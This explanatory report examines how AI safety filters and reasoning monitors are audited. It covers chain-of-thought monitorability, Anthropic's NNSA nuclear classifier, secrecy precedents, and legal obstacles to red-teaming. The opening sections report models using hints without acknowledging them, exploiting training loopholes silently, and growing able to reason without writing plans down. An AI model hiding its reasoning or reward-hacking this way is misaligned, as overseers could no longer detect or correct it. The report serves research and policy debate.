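A model's reasoning can be incomplete even if nobody penalizes it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers added hints about the answer to questions and checked whether the models acknowledged using them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News.

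This is a failure of faithfulness, meaning the text does not reflect how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which requires only that the reasoning reveal a dangerous action when the model needs to reason to carry it out. A model can use a hint without writing anything down. Long, complicated sabotage probably requires a written plan, so an overseer may still be able to catch it in reasoning that is otherwise unreliable.

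In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when asked to. This is encouraging because a model that cannot leave out a topic on request is less likely to hide it unprompted.

The evidence has since become less reassuring. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its reasoning better than any other current model, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. It also found that better base models and some design changes let models solve more without writing anything. OpenAI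 expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

Taylor and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to an estimate reported by 凤凰网科技. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The researchers had told the models to leave this content out, so the results don't show how often models omit things in ordinary use.

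Astra's design may explain part of its lead. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that the model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step text. In the reward calculation, changes like this reduce c, the reward a model loses by leaving its plan unwritten. A penalty that would have discouraged an older model from taking a shortcut might only stop a newer one from writing it down.

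### Leaving the reasoning unpenalized

Google and OpenAI both have a policy against penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, and Google cited its accident as an example of why. Redwood Research describes Anthropic's training against reasoning as accidental too, which suggests that Anthropic also meant to avoid it. Developers can still read the reasoning under this policy, and a monitor can block a dangerous action or alert staff, provided that its verdicts do not feed back into the model's training.

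Some feedback is hard to avoid in practice. As Korbak and colleagues explain, training a model to give final answers that look good can also change its reasoning, because the same parts of the model produce both. Developers also use the reasoning to find and close loopholes in their training tasks. Over many training runs, the loopholes that remain will tend to be those that models exploited without mentioning it in their reasoning.

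Under this policy, a developer that finds a bad plan in a model's reasoning cannot train the model not to write such plans. It has to improve the tests or find the bad behavior in the output instead, which is slower and sometimes impossible. Korbak and colleagues think some forms of direct training on reasoning might make models substantially safer, and they warn against promising unconditionally never to try them.

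Unpenalized reasoning can also contain material that a safety filter is meant to block. A model asked about a poison may work through dangerous details before it declines to answer. Refusal training on the final answer doesn't remove those details from the reasoning, so developers have a reason to keep the raw reasoning from users and often from outside testers. Another reason is that rival companies could train their own models on it.

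Some developers show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the raw text. Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, which says that a smaller model summarizes the longer stretches of reasoning, which occur in about 5% of cases. The same year, Google replaced the raw reasoning in AI Studio, its tool for developers, with summaries. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user said they had often noticed from the raw text that a model had misunderstood a request, or had failed to process a document and then answered as if it had read it. The user found the summaries useless for this. A reply in the thread defended summaries as a step forward but conceded that the value of raw thoughts was "clear".

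Showing users all of a model's reasoning might not help for long. Korbak and colleagues point out that users could then report problems, but that the developer would face legal and reputational pressure to make the reasoning look safe. If the developer gave in and trained the reasoning directly, users would see cleaner text but learn less from it. The paper makes no recommendation either way. Hiding the reasoning may protect its value as evidence, but then almost no one except the developer can use that evidence.

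Developers can at least publish how informative the hidden text is. Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed tests for this in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI now includes the results in its system cards and has added scores for models as old as o3. It has also released test data and code so that other companies can report comparable figures, but some of the tests rely on private or restricted data, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole set.

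## Filters built on classified knowledge

A developer that hides a model's reasoning from the public can still read it, but secrecy law may prevent the developer from seeing the evidence needed to audit a filter on nuclear weapons questions. The US government classifies much of the knowledge that makes some nuclear questions dangerous, and an AI company's staff normally have no right to see it.

Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had nevertheless built a classifier for such questions in partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

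### How Anthropic and the government built the classifier

NNSA knew which facts would help someone build a bomb, but it could not tell Anthropic. Anthropic had the conversations in which people might ask for those facts, but it could not share those conversations with NNSA because it had to protect its users' data. Neither could check the classifier's decisions on real conversations against everything the government knew.

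The work began with red-teaming in April 2024, when NNSA specialists started testing whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to develop weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, they worked in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. The company did not disclose the findings.

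After a year of this, NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, which could then turn it into a classifier without learning the secrets behind it.

To test the classifier without using anyone's conversations, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated more than 300 synthetic ones, some harmful and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the agency's comments and repeated the cycle.

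This was a sensible way around both restrictions, but it left a gap. If a question sounds ordinary and is dangerous only because of a fact that NNSA cannot reveal, the agency might have to leave that kind of question off the list and out of its example prompts. The classifier would then miss it, and the test would not record the miss.

### What 300 prompts can show

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed as harmless conversations it had mislabeled as harmful. Axios later corrected the story.

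The company published percentages without counts, but readers can work out the approximate counts. All the errors were misses, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong are the same prompts as the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed:

share of prompts that were harmful = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total only as more than 300. If it was below about 335, the classifier must have missed exactly 12 prompts, because no other whole number fits the published percentages. One set of counts that fits is:

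| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 218 | 12 | 230 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

If these prompts were a random sample of what people ask, the classifier's true recall would probably lie between about 91% and 97%. By the rule of three, finding no false positives among 85 benign prompts is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 3.5%.

That range matters because weapons inquiries are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful, and the classifier catches nine or ten of them. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would also flag about one harmless conversation, so nearly all its flags would be right. At 3.5%, it would flag about 350 harmless conversations, and nearly all its flags would be wrong. A test with 85 benign prompts cannot distinguish these two rates.

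A larger test would narrow the ranges, but the figures would still describe only prompts like those in the test, as with any artificial requests. In this case, the prompt writers also could not compare their prompts with a set of known attempts to build a bomb.

Repeating the cycle may also have inflated the results. If Anthropic refined and tested the classifier on the same prompts, the final score would partly reflect corrections for those prompts. The company did not specify in its announcement whether the last round used new prompts.

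A prompt test also cannot reveal whether a company has switched its filter on everywhere. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how another Anthropic filter, its biology classifiers, was inactive on contractor chats for 11 months. The classifiers could have scored perfectly in laboratory tests throughout that time.

### The classifier in use

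By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the nuclear classifier as an experiment on a percentage of Claude's traffic. The company called the real conversations "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones but said the classifier still performed well.

The classifier soon produced false positives. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic then used a tool that summarizes several flagged conversations together, and with this extra context the system correctly recognized them as harmless. This second step can reduce false positives, but it can't find harmful conversations the classifier missed because it only reviews flagged ones.

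The classifier also caught some deliberately worrying prompts that Anthropic's own red-teamers wrote during their routine work, without knowing that it was running. This is better evidence than a test designed with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic did not say how many such prompts the red-teamers wrote or how many got through, so the episode can't be used to estimate recall.

Even a review of random traffic would be less reliable here than on most other subjects. Anthropic's staff judged the conversations about the Middle East harmless, and they were very likely right, but they could more easily misjudge a technical question whose danger depends on classified facts. An NNSA physicist might recognize that danger at once, but NNSA does not see users' conversations.

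### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, so that others could build similar classifiers. The forum now has a program on nuclear risks. On its page *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the forum warns that publications on the subject could create hazards, and promises to release material only after experts have reviewed it.

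In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relied on NNSA. Anthropic does not publish NNSA's results. It does not receive them in full either, because NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive information.

This makes the protections harder to repair. If NNSA reported that a model's protections had weakened in some area, Anthropic might not know which questions caused the problem. Its engineers would have to guess at a correction and wait for the agency's next score.

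The arrangement also depends on good relations between the company and the government. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of Anthropic's technology. The dispute put at risk oversight by the only body with the knowledge to judge the classifier, though it had nothing to do with the classifier's quality.

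Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists chemical and biological evaluations in its table of contents but has no heading for nuclear ones. NNSA may still be testing the models, since the February card covered the subject in only a paragraph. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the testing has stopped or continues in secret.

### Three mistakes that secrecy covered

The public cannot tell whether secrecy is hiding errors in the nuclear classifier. Court and government records from older cases show how secrecy can hide ordinary mistakes in other security systems.

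In October 1948 a US Air Force B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia on a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilians whose widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, arguing that releasing it would harm national security. The trial judge offered to read the report in private and ruled for the widows when the government rejected the offer.

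The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It held that judges must decide for themselves whether a claim of secrecy is justified, but that a judge should not insist on seeing the documents, even in private, where there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The Court upheld the Air Force's claim without reading the report, and the widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded them.

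In 2000 Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the dead men, found the report, which the Air Force had since declassified, through an internet search. Its investigators had concluded that the plane was not safe to fly, because the Air Force had not made the engine changes that its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of fire. The report gave no technical description of the secret equipment.

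The families accused the government of deceiving the Supreme Court. A federal appeals court rejected the accusation in *Herring v. United States* (2005), because the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read to mean that the report would reveal how the B-29 worked, which was not clearly false. The officials may have acted in good faith, but a finding about neglected maintenance stayed out of court because no judge had looked at the report.

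*Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* concerned a filter for airline passengers, the No Fly List. In November 2004, FBI agent Kevin Kelley filled out a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The form asked agents to mark the watchlists a person should not be on. Kelley misread it and marked the ones Ibrahim should be on, which put her on the No Fly List by mistake. Police arrested her at San Francisco's airport in January 2005.

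Ibrahim sued in 2006. For years the government resisted disclosing her watchlist status and the reasons for it, relying on rules that protect transportation security, law enforcement methods and state secrets. Judge William Alsup wrote in his January 2014 findings that Kelley had learned of the mistake only when giving pretrial testimony in September 2013, nearly nine years after filling out the form. The government conceded at trial that Ibrahim was not a threat to national security, and Alsup ordered it to correct its records.

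Kelley, the agent, did not know about his mistake, so he could not have been trying to hide it. Finding the error required comparing the form with what he had meant to do, and secrecy kept Ibrahim's lawyers from making that comparison. It took Ibrahim eight years in court to get the comparison made, and most people on a watchlist cannot spend that long.

The third mistake was a set of weaknesses that government auditors had already found. In 2014 John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, completed an audit of computer security at John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), one of the agencies he had audited, marked passages as "sensitive security information", a label for unclassified material that the law keeps from the public to protect transportation.

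Roth objected that the passages described generic weaknesses and that the TSA had allowed similar information in earlier public reports. He appealed to the head of the agency, but the office that had marked the passages replied almost two months later and upheld its own decision. When Roth published the redacted audit in January 2015, he added a memo saying he feared that officials had used the label to conceal negative findings. He made a similar complaint in December 2016 about a summary of several airport audits.

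None of these mistakes was itself a dangerous secret. They stayed secret because they appeared in the same documents as sensitive material, or because officials treated everything about a system as sensitive. But the truth eventually came out in these cases, and governments release harmless information more readily than dangerous information. The cases therefore show that secrecy sometimes hides ordinary errors, but not how often.

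### Why some results should stay secret

The government has a stronger case for secrecy about the nuclear classifier than it had in any of these disputes. A full record of the classifier's misses would contain the dangerous questions and any answers the model gave. Anyone who obtained it would have weapons advice that government experts had confirmed was useful.

The questions could be informative even without the answers. If experts mark only one of two similar questions as harmful, they suggest that the difference between the questions matters. Enough such labels could help a reader infer classified facts.

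A model that learns from public sources can still combine public facts into something dangerous. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that the government classified the design under the Atomic Energy Act and made it illegal to distribute. A company that pushed its own model to produce such a design could have no right to share it, or perhaps even to keep it. This is a good reason to leave the testing to NNSA.

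Results from cybersecurity tests can be just as sensitive. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. A list of those vulnerabilities could help someone break into the systems until the government repaired them.

But complete secrecy leaves the public with rumors. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). An anonymous official told Finley that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. These accounts describe very different levels of danger. The agencies could have said which account was right without identifying any vulnerabilities.

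### Comparing the remedies

People with security clearances can examine a secret filter without making anything public. NNSA's staff already do part of this work, but they are judging a classifier they helped design. Specialists from outside the project would provide a more independent check.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes something similar for another secret test. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and gave the head of the NSA authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. According to the proposal, no qualified outsider can catch the agency's errors. The plan would bring in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and do not rely on AI companies for money.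 Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

These centers would be independent of the developers but less so of the government, since they work under contract to the Department of Defense. They would still be an improvement on an agency that checks only itself. Outsiders can also see little of the system that the NSA's standard is part of. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it.

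The most useful reviewer for the nuclear classifier would be someone with access to both the classified facts and a sample of real conversations. That person could find misses that neither NNSA nor Anthropic can find alone. Users might reasonably object to someone with government clearance reading their chats, so Anthropic would need to remove names and limit what the reviewer could report. The reviewer also could not explain every miss to Anthropic's engineers. They could label a conversation harmful without giving a reason, and Anthropic could train on that label, but a large set of labels might itself become sensitive.

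A person cleared to see an error may still not be allowed to tell others about it. Roth and the TSA officials responsible for the fixes could read the whole Kennedy Airport audit. The redactions hid parts of it from the public, who might have pressed those officials to fix the problems.

A judge who reads the evidence in private can overrule an agency, which a cleared adviser usually cannot do. In *Reynolds*, the judge would probably have learned from a private reading that much of the accident report concerned maintenance. The judge could then have given the widows those parts and withheld anything about the equipment. Congress created a similar process for criminal trials in the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which lets a judge approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document.

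Private review has a serious drawback if only the government explains the evidence. A judge may not know enough physics or computer science to notice what is missing. Courts can reduce this problem by letting the other side's lawyers see some of the material. A 2006 law allows this for sensitive security information in civil cases, if the lawyers show a substantial need for the information and pass a background check.

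Courts also have to wait for someone to sue. A researcher might sue if Anthropic closed their account after a false positive. When a filter misses a dangerous answer, a lawsuit is unlikely unless the answer leads to harm, because the person who received it has no reason to complain. Court review therefore suits false positives better than misses.

Public summaries take fewer resources and can cover both kinds of error. In 2015, after its investigators tried to smuggle prohibited items through airport checkpoints, Roth's office classified the detailed results, which could have helped a real attacker, and published a short unclassified summary. Anthropic's figures for the nuclear classifier are also a public summary, and a more useful one than most agencies provide.

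Anthropic could have improved the summary at little risk by including the number of harmful and benign prompts, the number of misses, and whether the final prompts were new. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these details about how to get a dangerous answer. The company could also publish the share of traffic that the classifier covers, though it has a better reason to withhold that, since a low figure might encourage people to try. Readers would still have to trust whoever wrote the summary, so it is more credible if a cleared outsider has checked it against the full record.

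Time limits force agencies to reconsider secrets they might otherwise keep out of habit. President Obama's 2009 order on classification made most historically valuable records public automatically after 25 years, unless an agency could justify an exception. The 2006 law set a shorter period for sensitive security information. After three years, a person who asks for it should normally get it, though there are broad exceptions, including one for current vulnerability assessments.

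For the families in *Reynolds*, declassification came decades too late to affect the lawsuit. Three years would also be a long time for an AI filter, which its developer may replace within months. A developer could instead publish a classifier's error counts when it retires that version and keep the prompts secret, since they may never be safe to release. The 2009 order similarly allowed agencies to keep information classified if it would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, and secrets under the Atomic Energy Act have no expiry date.

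## When testing a filter is illegal or against the terms of service

Secrecy law keeps Anthropic's staff from learning why some nuclear questions are dangerous, but they may still test their own classifier as often as they like. Testing filters for a few other harms can be a crime. More often, testing only breaks a company's terms of service, and the tester risks being sued or losing an account.

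### Testing for child sexual abuse images

Suppose a company wants to test whether its image model's filter stops people from creating child sexual abuse material. The most direct way is for staff to request such images and count how many the system produces. But if the test finds a fault in the filter, staff have made an image that British and American law generally forbid anyone to make or possess. The company also can't keep the image, show it to engineers or use it to retrain the filter, although it could do so with most other kinds of images that a filter fails to block.

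Lord Hanson (2025), a minister at Britain's Home Office, wrote in a November 2025 letter headed *Crime and Policing Bill* that the law blocked companies from this testing or exposed them to significant risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. Mithani (2025) found no federal protection for such testing in the United States either, in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders accept no such limits.

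Developers can test a model indirectly. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child abuse, suggests that a model able to produce images of children and images of nude adults can probably combine the two. A developer can check each ability separately without making anything illegal, but this doesn't show how often the filter around the model fails.

A model that fails one half of Thorn's test may not be safe either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary experiments in which her team automatically removed about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children. The model could still produce an image combining that concept with another, in this case a child wearing glasses.

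A developer could also run its test requests through the input classifier with the image model switched off. This would show how many requests the classifier misses, but not what the model would have drawn or whether an output classifier would have caught it.

Some developers rely on partners with legal permission to handle the material. Thorn's engineers do this for their own detection models, and they have to wait for a partner's feedback when a model performs badly. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said it would do more red-teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. Anthropic's engineers depend on partners in much the same way for the nuclear classifier.

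The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises companies to imitate how offenders misuse a system while staying within the law, but they can't fully do both for this crime. In 2024, companies including Meta and Microsoft committed to Thorn's safety principles, which call for red-teaming against AI-generated abuse images. Anthropic says its own experts test for child sexual exploitation. Few companies describe their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether companies test indirectly or accept some legal risk.

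### The British testing defense

British law has a defense for someone who needed to make an abuse image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could try to use this defense, but only after being charged, and would have to convince a court that the test was necessary.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, create a defense for people who get the minister's authorization before testing technology. They may investigate whether someone made or adapted a system to create prohibited material, or whether anyone could use it for that purpose. The second purpose covers ordinary image models and chatbots.

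The Act does not limit who can apply. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers said they had in mind AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. A university researcher could in principle qualify too, but would need the minister's approval.

The government's original plan covered only child abuse material. In November 2025 it widened the defense to include extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. For England and Wales, the final list covers:

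- making, distributing or possessing indecent photographs of children, including realistic computer-made ones
- possessing other prohibited images of children, such as drawings
- possessing written advice on abusing children
- possessing extreme pornography
- sharing intimate images without consent, or creating fake ones of adults
- publishing obscene material or sending indecent messages
- making, possessing or supplying a child abuse image generator

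Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists. Because the list includes written advice, an authorized tester could check a chatbot's answers about grooming as well as an image model's pictures. The list leaves out some other new offenses in the same Act, including one on pornographic images of sex between relatives, but the minister can add to it.

The Act leaves most of the conditions to later regulations. The regulations may let the minister impose conditions on testers, suspend or withdraw an authorization, charge fees, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government also promised that a group of experts would work out how testers should protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal images and look after their own wellbeing.

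The power to write these regulations took effect on June 29, 2026, but testers remain under the old law until the minister uses it to create the defense. That does not appear to have happened by late 2026. The new offense of making or possessing an abuse image generator, which has a maximum sentence of five years, was also not yet in force in August 2026. According to the UK government's factsheet on the Act (2026), the testing defense should eventually allow approved organizations to possess such generators to study what they can do.

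Even then, the defense will apply only to criminal charges in the United Kingdom. If a British charity tests a model that runs on American servers, the defense may protect the charity but leave the American company in possession of an illegal image. The defense also won't stop a developer from closing a tester's account.

The government is allowing tests but not requiring them, so a company that would rather not know about its filter's failures doesn't have to look for them. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

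### American law and the bills in Congress

Orrick's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that US federal law forbids images "indistinguishable" from those of a real child engaged in sexual conduct. It also forbids drawings and other depictions that are obscene or lack serious artistic value. The child need not exist, so it is no defense that the image came from a test and shows nobody real.

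*Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) explains that the US Constitution puts some limits on prosecutions. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images because the defendant had kept them at home, where an older Supreme Court decision protects private possession of obscene material. The charges of producing and distributing images remained. The ruling would not help a company much, because its staff would be producing the images on company computers.

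Section 230 shields internet companies from many lawsuits over what users post, but a speaker in Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* points out that it offers no protection from federal criminal law. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law on possession, but a state cannot exempt anyone from federal law.

A developer that doesn't test may also face legal risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) argues that simply providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to criminal liability for what users make with it, though they can reduce the risk.

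Pfefferkorn would prefer Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor, a law protecting good-faith testers from prosecution. The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute them, and the president could issue an executive order. But a later administration could withdraw either one, just as President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. A promise by federal prosecutors also would not bind state prosecutors. Companies could negotiate separate agreements with the Justice Department, though the department could hardly negotiate with everyone who needs one.

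The main bills before Congress in 2025 and 2026 addressed parts of the problem other than testing. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, introduced in July 2025, would encourage developers to find and remove known abuse images from their training data, according to the Office of Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* adds that the bill would give legal protection to companies that follow its guidelines in good faith. The bill would help a company clean its data but would not cover testing what the finished model produces. The ENFORCE Act, which the Senate passed in December 2025, would set the same penalties for AI-made material as for other abuse images.

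The Safe Cloud Storage Act comes closer to what testers need. It would limit the liability of companies that store abuse material for the police, according to the Senate record on Congress.wiki (2026). BillTrack50 lists its last action as "held at the desk" on May 21, 2026, meaning it was waiting for the House to act. The bill suggests that senators are willing to protect companies that handle illegal images, if the purpose is good and narrow and the police are involved.

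In June 2026, two senators proposed adding the STOP CSAM Act to the annual defense bill. MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026) describes it as a way for victims to sue companies that host abuse material. If it passes without an exception for testing, lawyers may become even more reluctant to let staff create or store test images.

Pfefferkorn told Mithani that a testing law also faces political opposition because some people in Congress see it as a favor to big technology companies they think deserve punishment. She suggested a short bill modeled on the REPORT Act of 2024. That law extended to one year the time companies must preserve the abuse material they report, after Stanford researchers found that evidence was disappearing before the police could use it. The Senate passed the act unanimously.

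A law permitting testing would help only companies that want to test. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post about an essay by Pfefferkorn, supports a change in the law but expresses doubt that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has much interest in making its model safer. Such a law also wouldn't reach offenders who run open models on their own computers.

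### Terms of service and account bans

Testers of other filters are more often restricted by the developer's terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, have prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures, which is what a red-teamer tries to do. Breaking such terms is usually not a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that researchers would not violate the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, by creating fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, even though the sites' terms prohibited such profiles.

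But a company can still sue a tester or close their account. Both have happened to people studying social media. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting data on its political advertising. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2024, after the organization had spent months defending itself.

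For someone measuring a filter's recall, a ban may be the more immediate obstacle. Suppose the filter really catches 80% of harmful requests, and an independent researcher wants to estimate this figure to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The researcher needs to send about

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

harmful requests, and the filter will catch about 197 of them. If the company closes any account after ten flagged requests, the test will end after about 13. With ten of 13 caught, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 92%. A promise not to sue would not change this result.

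The researcher could open new accounts, but that may break another rule and make the activity look more suspicious. A trusted access program would not help either, because it relaxes the filter the researcher wants to measure.

### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) reviewed how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney treated outside testers. Several had promised not to sue people who look for ordinary security flaws, such as a way to steal customer data, but these promises did not clearly cover research on harmful or biased answers. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow the rules and still lose the protection.

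The group included people who had experienced these problems, such as the artist Reid Southen, who had found that Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen after the first results appeared, and again after Southen opened a new account and published more. The dispute was about copyright rather than dangerous material, but it shows how easily a company can interrupt research that embarrasses it. Most users who lose an account have no research to publish, so bans of this kind may be more common than the public cases suggest.

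Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow sensible rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbor would protect those people's accounts. To provide it, a company could let independent organizations, such as universities, choose which researchers receive protected accounts, and could also give every suspended researcher an explanation and a fair appeal.

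They did not think the companies' own researcher programs were an adequate substitute. These programs reached too few kinds of people, offered too little funding and let each company choose who could examine it.

In March 2024 the group published an open letter asking for these protections. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The brief points out that people who test ordinary software have company safe harbors, established ways to report flaws and some protection under Justice Department policy, whereas people who study AI safety have nothing comparable.

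The proposal had some effect before the letter appeared. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though it is somewhat unclear what these terms cover.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

Protecting testers from lawsuits does little good if nobody acts on what they find. In 2025 many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which adapts the reporting system for software flaws to AI. They propose a standard report form, company programs that accept reports of all kinds of AI flaws, and a shared center to pass reports on.

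On the form, the tester would give details such as the system's version, how to reproduce the problem and which policy the behavior violates. A tester who also includes a conversation identifier doesn't have to copy out any dangerous text, because the developer can look up the exchange in its own records if it has kept them.

Developers train their models in similar ways, so a technique that defeats one company's filter may defeat another's. Reporting it to one company usually doesn't help the others, and the researcher may have no legal protection for checking whether their systems share the fault. A shared center for these reports could warn all the companies at once. Attackers would want to steal its collection of unrepaired weaknesses, so it would need strong security and firm limits on who receives each report.

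### The Copyright Office's decision

The US ban on breaking digital locks can put people who test AI systems at legal risk. The ban once had an exemption for researchers who read secret web blocklists. In the 2024 round of exemptions, researchers asked for one that would cover testing AI systems for bias, harmful output and similar faults.

Boucher, an independent researcher, told the Copyright Office that the lack of clear protection had "a real chilling effect" on this work. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, also urged the Office to protect the work.

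The Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice. The Office concluded that most of the problems researchers described came from the companies' control over their platforms. If a company bans a tester for breaking its terms, an exemption from copyright law does not restore the account. This reasoning is sound but limited, and it supports Longpre and colleagues' argument that testers need protection from account bans as well as lawsuits.

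The Office also indicated that some common methods, such as writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards, do not break a digital lock. This probably helps most people who test a chatbot through its normal interface. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers may still be liable if they break encryption for a purpose other than security.

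Security researchers already have a separate exemption, so whether a test is legal can depend on whether the fault counts as a security flaw. A weakness that lets people obtain attack code from a model may qualify, but a filter that wrongly blocks questions about contraception probably does not, even though it also needs correcting. If the developer has encrypted a classifier that runs inside an app, a researcher may be allowed to decrypt it to study the first fault but not the second.

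The exemptions granted in 2024 last until October 2027. In the previous round, researchers had to submit new petitions in the summer of the year before the decision, so on the same schedule they would have needed to apply in mid-2026. Even a successful petition would not require a company to allow testing on its servers.

### HackerOne's safe harbor

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), whose platform Anthropic uses to receive reports about Fable 5's cyber filter, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. A company that adopts the safe harbor promises to treat good-faith testing as authorized, take no legal action over it, and make limited exceptions to terms of service that would forbid it. It also promises to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorized work.

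The commitments HackerOne listed cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and they do not include a promise to keep researchers' accounts open. An exception to the terms of service may remove the company's reason for a ban, but an automatic system can still suspend a tester before anyone checks whether the exception applies.

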